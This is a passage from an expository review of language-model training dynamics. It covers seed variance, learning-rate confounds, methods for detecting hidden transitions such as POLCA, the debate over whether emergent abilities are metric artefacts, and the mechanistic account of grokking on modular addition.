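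Two of the ten runs at this size were outliers, so a researcher who trained only one seed would have had a one in five chance of unknowingly studying an abnormal model. In the other eight runs, the first change of state came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of more than 20,000 steps, whereas at 160 million parameters it came at step 2,000 in every run.

Earlier collections were narrower. One offers ten GPT-2 runs across two model sizes, with 600 checkpoints each. Another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds but has not released the checkpoints.

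### Why the models are usually small

Small models make dense checkpoints and repeated seeds practical. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads help to work out the meaning of ambiguous words, divides its work by model size. It covers all 154 checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model but only 20 for each of the other models. It uses the smallest model to develop the method, and that model's extra seeds to check whether the results hold up. It then analyzes in detail the 410-million-parameter model, which did the task nearly as well as the 12-billion-parameter one.

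The drawback of small models is that they can't do very much. On four of the eight benchmarks that van der Wal and colleagues used, every model up to 410 million parameters stayed at chance, so researchers can't use these runs to study how models come to pass those tests, however many seeds and checkpoints they have. Very small models can also get worse as training continues. In all but the largest size, accuracy dropped somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Van der Wal and colleagues link this drop to a known problem in models whose internal representations have too few dimensions for their vocabulary.

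### When the recipe changes during the run

Ideally, nothing about the training conditions would change while a mechanism forms. Large language models rarely, if ever, meet this standard, because engineers nearly always vary the learning rate. Pythia's learning rate rises over roughly the first 2,000 steps and then declines. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the speed at which the models' representations changed followed roughly the same curve, peaking near step 2,000. The peak may be partly due to larger weight updates rather than a special stage of learning.

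OLMo 2's training has a much larger change near the end. As *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes, AI2 first trains the model on a broad mixture of text, then switches to selected data while lowering the learning rate to zero. This works well for performance, but if a researcher sees the model change in this phase, either the new data or the falling learning rate could explain it.

Li and Subramani (2026) ran into this problem in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, when they followed circuits through the training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They used eight checkpoints from the main phase, which covers about 4 trillion tokens, and one from the end of each of two separate final phases of about 51 billion tokens. For every test example, they estimated which attention heads and MLPs contributed most to the answer and took the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. They then calculated "reuse",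 the average share of a circuit's components that appear in at least 95 per cent of the examples' circuits. If the model solves every addition problem with the same components, reuse is 100 per cent.

They also measured how much the task depends on the shared components:

necessity = (accuracy after ablating random components − accuracy after ablating the shared ones) / normal accuracy

The random set has the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs as the shared set. If a model normally scores 80 per cent, but 70 without the random components and 30 without the shared ones, necessity is (70 − 30) / 80, or 50 per cent.

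In the final phase, which is little more than 1 per cent of training, accuracy rose from 2 to 37 per cent on addition, from 27 to 60 per cent on an easy science test, and from 38 to 98 per cent on a multiple-choice task about colours. The circuit measurements also changed, though not all in the same direction. Reuse on the colour task rose to between 30 and 33 per cent, from at most 15 per cent for most of the main phase.

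One task requires the model to work out which of two people receives something. For example, it should complete "After Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On this task, reuse fell from around 20 per cent to 7 per cent. Necessity, measured with larger circuits, fell from 50–70 per cent to 9–13 per cent.

Li and Subramani think the scores probably jumped because the new data resembles the tests. That's plausible, especially for a multiple-choice format that the model may have rarely seen before, but the learning rate could also have contributed. In one experiment, AI2 trained four versions of a model at different learning rates and then lowered each rate to zero. The versions with higher rates had a worse loss before the decay and caught up during it. So a checkpoint taken at a high learning rate can understate how good the model will be once the rate falls, which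 may explain part of a late jump.

The measurements also have problems. Accuracy on several tasks was close to chance for most of the main phase, so ablation could not lower it much. Counted this way, the model has only 272 components, so removing even a few at random harms performance considerably. The falling necessity on the name task is the clearest result. It shows that the model came to depend less on that set of shared components, but not whether the data or the learning rate was responsible.

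Forking four runs from the last checkpoint of the main phase would separate the effect of the data from that of the learning rate. One run would keep the old data and learning rate, one would change only the data, one only the learning rate, and one both. If necessity fell whenever the data changed, regardless of the learning rate, the data would be the likely cause. If it fell only when both changed, neither change alone would explain the drop.

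AI2 made such an experiment practical by publishing the 1-billion-parameter model's checkpoint and optimiser state from the end of the main phase, along with the configuration and data order of the final phase. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a rerun of the final phase from that checkpoint that replaced some of the training text and changed nothing else. The rerun took 23,852 updates, compared with 1.9 million for the main phase.

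Another solution is to plan the learning-rate schedule from the start so that checkpoints can be compared. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a model with the OLMo 2 design, keeping the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. They saved checkpoints along the way and trained each one separately for another 5 billion tokens, lowering the rate to zero on the same mixture of data. The resulting models had all been through the same final phase and differed only in how much training came before it. Each checkpoint requires an extra 5 billion tokens of training, so this method suits a study of a few well-chosen points better than one that needs hundreds.

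*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) applies a similar control to changes in the data. Its researchers retrained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 for 100,000 steps from the original starting parameters, using the original batches except where they had inserted material for their experiments. They followed AI2's learning rate for 90,000 steps and then lowered it to zero. For the control, they took AI2's checkpoint from step 90,000 and lowered its learning rate in the same way, without the inserted material. They did not use AI2's model at step 100,000 because its learning rate was still high, which would have made the comparison unfair. Training their own model took 15 days on eight H100 processors, but the control needed only 10,000 more steps.

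## Detecting when a behaviour changes during training

A language model's total loss usually falls smoothly, even when particular abilities appear abruptly. The total is an average over every token in varied text, so a sudden improvement on a few tokens barely changes it. To detect when a behaviour changed, researchers have to break the loss into smaller parts or measure something else.

### How abrupt changes add up to a smooth curve

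Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest how many abrupt changes could produce a smooth curve. They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, and that a model either has each one or lacks it. They also assume that models learn the most useful skills first, and that the frequencies of the skills follow a power law. The share of tokens that need the kth most common skill is then

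p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α sets how quickly the frequencies fall and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes them add up to 1. If each token needs one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a, then the total loss after n skills is approximately

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

This curve is smooth, although each skill arrives in a single jump. Michaud and colleagues also suggest that the number of steps needed to learn a skill may be inversely proportional to its frequency, p_k, so a skill half as common would take twice as long.

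Suppose α is 1, the most common skill takes 1,000 steps to learn, and learning a skill cuts the loss on its tokens from 4 to 1. The probability of the right token then rises from about 2 per cent to about 37 per cent.

| Skill | Share of tokens that need it | Step at which the model learns it | Fall in total loss | Total loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60.8% | 1,000 | 1.82 | 2.18 |
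| 2nd | 15.2% | 4,000 | 0.46 | 1.72 |
| 3rd | 6.8% | 9,000 | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| 10th | 0.6% | 100,000 | 0.02 | 1.17 |

The tenth skill lowers the loss on its own tokens as much as the first skill did, but it lowers the total loss by only 0.02. Skill frequencies in real text are probably much more even. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at about 0.083 for language, which would mean the most common skill covers only about 8 per cent of tokens, so even the first drop in total loss would be small.

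They tested the idea on a dataset built to satisfy their assumptions. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network must determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits, out of 100, is odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times for different subtasks, and the average loss fell smoothly.

It is less clear that language models learn this way. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens fell at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several. They interpret this to mean that most tokens depend on several skills. They concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth, and that some of the jumps could be noise because they had only one run of each size. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters,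 but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. This makes the model less useful for studying emergence, which is mostly about changes over training steps.

### From the loss curve to single tokens

The crudest method is to plot the slope of the total loss and look for a bump. It needs only the loss, which every training run records, and it shows when any change large enough to affect the average happened. The formation of induction heads produces a small bump, but the tenth skill in the example above would not. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that a flat slope is not evidence that nothing changed. A bump also doesn't show which ability improved.

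A score for one ability, computed at every checkpoint, can show when that ability changes. The score might be accuracy on subject-verb agreement, or the in-context learning score, which compares the loss late in a text with the loss near its beginning. Such scores can reveal a change that the total loss hides, but only in abilities that somebody has thought to test. A broad benchmark can hide changes as the total loss does, by averaging over questions that need different skills.

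Researchers who follow the loss on individual tokens don't have to choose an ability in advance. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models with 124 million parameters, each with a different seed and data order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end. At each checkpoint they measured surprisal, the loss computed with a base-2 logarithm, on the same million tokens of unseen text.

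They then fitted a smooth curve to each token's surprisal and calculated several statistics. A token's "age of acquisition" is the step at which its curve first gets halfway from chance to its lowest value. Its "forgettability" is the sum of all the rises in the curve.

Many tokens' curves had sudden drops and rises that the average did not show, and these tended to recur across the five runs. One such token was "lane" after "fast", in an advertisement for an app-building tool called fastlane. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93 per cent of other tokens' curves. The changes therefore can't all come from the random starting parameters or from the text in a particular batch. Chang and colleagues conclude that some learning becomes possible only once the model has reached a certain state. However, the runs shared their other training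 settings, which could have made some of the changes occur at similar times.

A token's frequency in the training data explained 76 per cent of the variation in age of acquisition, but only 8 per cent of the variation in forgettability. The token's probability given the previous four tokens explained another 15 per cent of the variation in forgettability, and unlikely sequences were more forgettable.

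These curves can mislead. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that had very early ages of acquisition despite being very unlikely in context. Almost none of them ever improved on chance by more than 5 per cent. Their curves had dipped slightly at the start of training, and because this was their lowest point, the formula counted the dip as learning. A curve can also stay flat while the model changes its method, for example from guessing a token by its frequency to working it out from the context. A curve for a single token also doesn't show which other tokens improved for the same reason.

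### Clustering examples by how their loss changes

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, group tokens whose loss changes in similar ways, assuming that these tokens rely on the same skill. Ordinary loss curves aren't always enough for this, because a token may need several skills that the model learns at different times, and two unrelated skills may improve at the same time. The researchers therefore also divide each token's loss according to the direction in which the parameters moved, a method they call POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation).

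They first choose the directions. At regular intervals during training, they compute the direction in which the slope of the loss changes fastest, excluding any already chosen. This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. They then discard any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole run, because some directions only capture the parameters oscillating.

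They then estimate how much of the change in each token's loss came from movement along each direction:

POLCA(x, b; t) ≈ (g · d) + ½ λ d²

Here x is the token, b is the direction, g and λ are the slope and curvature of the token's loss along b, and d is the distance the parameters moved along b between two checkpoints. If g is −0.5, d is 0.2 and λ is 1, the movement changed the loss by −0.1 + 0.02, or −0.08. Computing λ for every token would take too much computation, so the method estimates it from the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset. Adding up the changes over training gives a separate loss curve for every token and direction.

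Finally, they take one direction at a time, drop the tokens whose loss rose along it, and cluster the remaining curves by shape. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, sets aside curves that fit no cluster. They date a breakthrough in each curve to the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the loss along the direction and Δ is a short interval. They call this the start of the breakthrough, although for a falling loss the expression as written is largest where the drop levels off. A cluster has a "hidden" breakthrough if the average date comes after the ordinary loss curve has flattened.

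One test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add two three-digit numbers. Clustering ordinary loss curves largely separated the answer's digits by position, but it did not find the skill of carrying a 1 from the column to the right. The table shows the highest share of carries in any cluster, and the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough after step 1,000.

| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
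|---|---|---|
| Loss of each token | 51% | 0% |
| Change in each token's loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change due to individual parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

A cluster with 51 per cent carries is little better than chance, since nearly half of the columns in random sums receive a carry. POLCA had an advantage in this comparison because it produces clusters for many directions, so it has more chances to produce a very pure one. But the method in the third row also produced clusters for 50 parameters and reached only 79 per cent.

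Random directions did nearly as well as the chosen ones at finding carries, so dividing the loss by direction seems to matter more for this than which directions the researchers use. The choice of directions has a much larger effect on the number of hidden breakthroughs. The definition sets no minimum size for a breakthrough, so a small fluctuation late in training could count as one.

The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded four of the 30 directions because they oscillated. In 22 of the other 26, they could describe at least one cluster with one or two parts of speech. One cluster consisted of predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, noun phrases that rename the noun before them and similar phrases in lists had opposite changes in loss. Some of these clusters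 changed suddenly while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. Some random groups of tokens would also share a part of speech, so 22 out of 26 is less impressive without a comparison to random groups.

POLCA needs closely spaced checkpoints and a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have tried it only on small models. The clusters show which tokens improved together, but researchers still have to work out what computation those tokens share and test their answer by ablation.

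### Sorting checkpoints into states

Another approach sorts checkpoints into states using statistics of the weights instead of behaviour, as van der Wal and colleagues did with the repeated Pythia runs. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) fits a hidden Markov model to 14 such statistics across many runs. This model assumes that a run is always in one of a few unobserved states, that each state has its own typical statistics, and that the next state depends only on the current one. The fitted model provides a map of the routes that runs take between states.

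Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks with different seeds on each of several tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, all 40 runs passed through the same states in the same order. When the researchers removed two parts of the architecture that make training more stable, the sequence of states split into branches near the beginning. Runs on one branch reached the target accuracy after about 3,500 steps on average, and runs on the other after about 7,300. The sequence also branched on modular addition, the standard task for studying grokking, but the branches disappeared when the researchers added a normalisation layer and used smaller batches.

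A state is called a "detour" if some runs skip it and the runs that spend more time in it take longer to learn. On the three tasks whose maps had branches, the time spent in each state explained between 90 and 98 per cent of the variation in learning time. The calculation uses the whole run, so it isn't a forecast.

The number of states depends partly on what the researchers measure. For modular addition, the best fit had six states when it used all 14 statistics but 15 states when it used only the overall size of the weights, so a boundary between states doesn't necessarily mark a natural stage of learning. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies the same 14 statistics to language models trained on data in different orders, and uses five states. Researchers can then compare how long each model spends in each state, but they can't tell what it learns there.

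### Whether the metric creates the jump

All these methods are meant to find changes that an average hides, but a metric can also make a gradual change look sudden. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this objection to the abilities that Wei and colleagues had catalogued. Many of the scores for those abilities came from metrics that give no credit for a partly correct answer.

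Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the accuracy on each token is p and errors are independent, the score is p¹⁰. As token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and then to 0.98, the score rises from about 0.11 to 0.35 and then to 0.82. The second gain in token accuracy is smaller than the first, but the second gain in score is about twice as large. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence was right, the sudden improvement in larger models became gradual.

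Their examples compared models of different sizes, but the same thing can happen across checkpoints. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a threshold has a similar effect, because a steadily rising score turns a pass-or-fail result from 0 to 1 at a single point. Defining emergence as the step at which the correct token becomes the most probable is a good way to date an ability, but it therefore can't show that the ability arrived suddenly.

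Several groups have replied by looking for sharp changes in continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy stayed at chance (25 per cent) until the training loss fell to about 2.2, after which accuracy rose. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, followed the same pattern.

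Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four answers, so lower is better. The score was already falling before the threshold, but it was no better than the 0.75 a model gets by giving each answer a probability of 25 per cent. They conclude that the threshold remains even with continuous metrics. But performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so their result is stronger evidence that improvement started late than that it was sudden. The early fall in the Brier score also means that the models' probabilities were changing while their accuracy was flat, perhaps because the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers.

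*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tests models trained on addition with longer numbers than they saw in training. It replaces the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the loss on the worst token in the answer. Runs with different seeds still fell into separate clusters, so the all-or-nothing score can't be the only reason that some runs seemed to succeed and others to fail. However, this result compares different runs, and a run could still reach the successful cluster gradually.

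*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. This is closer to the evidence required for the reply, but the measures may be related, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures.

Berti and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks in the original debate, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, still jumps under the alternative metrics. They also criticise the test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide which metrics show emergence. Four models of increasing size that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would fail it, despite the jump from 20 to 90.

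So the metric explains some sudden changes but not all. POLCA's hidden breakthroughs are also evidence against the objection, since loss is continuous, but a sceptic could say that the researchers searched many directions and clusters for curves with sharp bends. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism.

### What counts as a phase transition

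The dispute is harder to settle because researchers use "phase transition" loosely. In physics, the term means a qualitative change in a large system when a quantity such as temperature reaches a critical value, as when water freezes. Hu and colleagues use it for any period in which the loss curve switches from bending one way to bending the other and performance doesn't return to chance. An S-shaped curve that takes half the run to fall would qualify. Other researchers reserve the term for changes that look abrupt on a plot, but how abrupt a change looks depends on the axis. On a plot that runs to a million steps, a change between steps 1,000 and 10,000 takes up less than 1 per cent of a linear axis, but a sixth of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1.

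"Transition" is a safer word for a comparatively fast qualitative change, if researchers also report what they measured, how long the change took and how far apart the checkpoints were. Even then, a sharp change in behaviour may come from many small changes in the components, as Singh and colleagues found with induction heads. To check this, researchers have to measure the model's internals. For example, progress measures track the gradual growth of a known mechanism, and the local learning coefficient describes the shape of the loss around the current parameters.

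## Grokking: how a network learns modular addition

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 plus 20 is 7, because 120 is one full turn plus 7. There are only 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions, so a small network can memorise the answers to those in its training data, but it has to learn to add to answer the rest. Networks trained on tasks like this often memorise first and learn the general rule much later. This change is probably the best-understood transition in the study of training.

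### The discovery

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. They gave the network part of each table and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn that 12 comes after 11 only from the equations.

In their best-known run, a network learned division from half of the table. It answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the other half until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to get close to perfect. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

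The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a task that involved combining permutations, when the network was trained on between 25 and 30 per cent of the table, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. The network never generalised on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, even with 95 per cent of the table.

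Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, and found traces of a circle.

### The algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the circle was for. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on addition modulo 113. It trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, about 3,830, and every step used all of them, so one step was one epoch. Training ran for 40,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which shrank the parameters by 0.1 per cent at every step. The network fitted its training pairs early on and generalised after around 10,000 epochs.

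The trained network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting p. The network never handles the angles directly. Its embedding, the table that turns each input symbol into activations, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the MLP multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the sum:

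cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then compare the result with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This last step needs no further multiplication of activations, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store. The score is highest when a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the highest-scoring answer is the correct one. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores, with some frequencies counting more than others:

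score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

If p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the right answer is 2. At k = 1, the number 3 has a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of −0.59, and 4 has a cosine of 0.31 and a sine of −0.95. The identities give the sum a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59. These are also the cosine and sine of 2, so the answer 2 gets a score of (−0.81)² + 0.59², or 1. The table adds the scores at k = 2, with equal weight.

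| Answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but the second increases its lead from 0.69 to 2.5. Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is 113. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the two scores rules it out.

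The main network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies available: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation by ablating ten directions in the MLP's output, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly. Keeping only those directions halved the network's original loss. Four more networks with different seeds used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, although the frequencies varied.

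### Measuring the circuit before it shows

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could go back and measure how much of it was present at each training checkpoint. They used two progress measures, restricted loss and excluded loss.

Both measures start from the scores the network gives every answer for every pair (a, b). A Fourier transform rewrites these scores as a sum of waves in a and b. For the restricted loss, the researchers keep only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, plus a constant, and compute the loss. This shows how well the network would do with the addition circuit alone. For the excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies and compute the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers follow no regular pattern, so they should be spread over all the waves and survive the removal of a few. A high excluded loss therefore means the network relies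 on the addition circuit even for the pairs it was trained on.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The restricted loss fell during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, which shows that the addition circuit was improving, and the excluded loss rose, which shows that the network was coming to depend on it. Neither change was visible in the training or test loss. The test loss stayed high because the memorised part of the network was still adding large, useless scores to the answers for unseen pairs. Test performance improved suddenly only in the last phase, cleanup, when the network lost most of what it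 had memorised. The sum of the squared weights fell throughout circuit formation and then dropped sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay was involved in both.

The test loss is a continuous measure and also fell suddenly, so the jump in this case is not an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. The hidden progress is not perfectly smooth, because the restricted loss bends at about the point where the test loss begins to drop.

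Researchers can compute these measures only after training, because they need the finished network to know which frequencies to keep. Choosing them this way guarantees that the restricted loss will be low at the end of training, but not that it will start falling thousands of epochs before the test loss, so the timing is still informative. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that doesn't need the final frequencies, in which they compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest. Researchers would still have to know that the network was going to use waves. In all five runs the network had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times, which the researchers had no way to predict.

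### Competition between two solutions

The progress measures show how the network changed, but not why it would replace a solution that already got every training question right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that weight decay favours the solution that needs smaller parameters for the same output. They write the total loss as

L = L_prediction + ½α‖θ‖²

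where ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters) and α is the strength of the weight decay. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower the first term by raising the scores of the right answers, which makes it more confident. This usually requires larger parameters, which raise the second term.

Suppose a memorising circuit needs a norm of 30 to give the right answer a score of 10, and an addition circuit needs a norm of only 20. The penalty is 450α for memorising and 200α for adding, so Varma and colleagues call the addition circuit more "efficient". Gradient descent can reduce the total loss by strengthening the addition circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though the training answers don't change.

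The generalising circuit's efficiency explains the delay only if the network also learns the memorising circuit faster. Otherwise, the network would generalise from the start. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation where gradient descent set the strengths of two fixed lookup tables, one that generalised and one that didn't. The delay appeared when the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn. When both tables were learned equally fast, test loss fell immediately, and when the generalising table was less efficient, test loss never fell.

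This account also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it needs a larger norm as the training set grows, while a circuit that adds does not need to change. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. To test this, the team measured memorisation in networks trained on random labels, and addition in networks trained on large datasets. The norm needed for a given score rose with dataset size for memorisation and stayed constant for addition, although it varied a lot between seeds.

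Varma and colleagues then derived two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported:

- **Ungrokking.** If a network has already generalised and training continues on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution, so the network should go back to it. They trained networks on all the pairs and then on subsets of various sizes. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell from almost perfect to almost zero. The strength of weight decay made no difference to where this happened. They had predicted this too, because weight decay penalises both circuits by the same rule.
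- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, neither solution has much of an advantage, so a network might end up with a mixture of both and generalise only partly. The team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six finished with middling test accuracy. One of them reached 83 per cent.

Ungrokking is better evidence for the theory than semi-grokking. The researchers predicted both the sharp threshold and its independence from weight decay. Networks often forget old skills when they are trained on new data, but here the researchers only removed examples. The theory allowed for semi-grokking but didn't require it, and the researchers suspect that many of the partly generalised runs would have generalised fully with more training.

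Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the part of the account that concerns speed. They compared how long transformers of different sizes took to learn modular division with how long they took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Small models learned division faster than they could memorise, and generalised without a delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Larger models memorised faster, and the delay became consistent at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising, though with a systematic offset. From measurements on smaller primes, they predicted that no model size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. At 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten seeds.

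### Whether weight decay is necessary

The most serious difficulty for the efficiency account is that networks can grok without weight decay, as the famous division run did. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has some other tendency towards efficient solutions, which weight decay reinforces. This would explain why networks still grok without weight decay, but more slowly. The suggestion is reasonable, but their experiments don't test it.

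In Nanda and colleagues' setup, the network did not grok without regularisation, which is any change to training that discourages overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked in place of weight decay at some settings, but a penalty on the absolute size of the parameters, which pushes many of them to zero, did not. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives grokking without weight decay in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, so weight decay cannot explain the delay in every case.

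Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, controlled the weight norm during training to test its effect. They first trained small networks on modular addition in the usual way, and the networks generalised at nearly the same norm each time. They then rescaled the weights after every training step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The networks still generalised, but the time they took grew exponentially with the norm. Over the range tested, a 10 per cent higher norm roughly doubled that time.

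So the parameters don't have to shrink to a particular size before the network can generalise. This is consistent with the efficiency account, since a network with a fixed norm can still raise its scores by putting more of that norm into the efficient circuit. But adding a normalisation layer, which most language models have, altered the effect, because such a layer separates the size of the weights from the size of the outputs. Truong and colleagues also cite Golechha, who found grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay and while the norm was growing. The norm seems to control when grokking happens in some networks and to matter much less in others.

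### Shortening the delay or lengthening it

There are several ways to shorten or remove the 100,000-step delay. The easiest is to use more data. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60 per cent of the pairs or more, the network generalised immediately. Stronger weight decay also helps. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and weight decay when weight decay is weak, and finds that measured delays on modular addition match this prediction. Doubling either should therefore halve the delay, at least until training becomes unstable.

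Other methods change the gradients. One, described in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), amplifies the components that change slowly from step to step, which made grokking more than 50 times faster. Another removes the component that points along the parameters. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that Yıldırım nearly eliminated the delay by redesigning the network so that magnitudes could not vary freely.

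Researchers who study emergence have often deliberately prolonged the delay between memorising and generalising. Power and colleagues normally trained with weight decay for 100,000 steps. For the division run, they switched weight decay off and trained for up to a million steps, "for emphasizing how late into the optimization process the generalization can begin". Their experiments had shown that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods. A long delay is useful for research because it separates memorising from generalising and leaves thousands of checkpoints in between.

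In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally occur, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues explain that grokking appeared in the first case because the network started with very large parameters, so it memorised quickly and weight decay then took a long time to shrink the parameters. Being able to switch the delay in generalisation on and off is good evidence about its cause. It also means that we can't infer much from grokking on a task about how networks learn that task under ordinary conditions.

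Even for modular addition, grokking occurs only under narrow conditions. With a modulus of 53, the network never generalised at the usual weight decay, so Nanda and colleagues had to increase it fivefold. With a modulus of 401, they couldn't produce grokking. The network generalised at once when trained on 20 or 30 per cent of the pairs, and never did when trained on 5 or 10 per cent.

Networks can learn abruptly even without the delay seen in grokking. Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at every step. Because there was no fixed training set to memorise, training and test loss fell together, in several abrupt drops as the network learned different digits of the answer. When the team limited the training data to 700 examples, the gap between training and test loss returned. They conclude that grokking occurs when networks are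 trained with limited data and regularisation on a skill they learn abruptly.

### Grokking in language models

Language models train under very different conditions. They usually see most of their text only once, so they have little chance to memorise it by repetition. They learn many skills at once, and no single skill has a natural division into training and test examples. Researchers who look for grokking in pretraining (the main phase of training on general text) therefore have to decide what counts as fitting the data and what counts as generalising.

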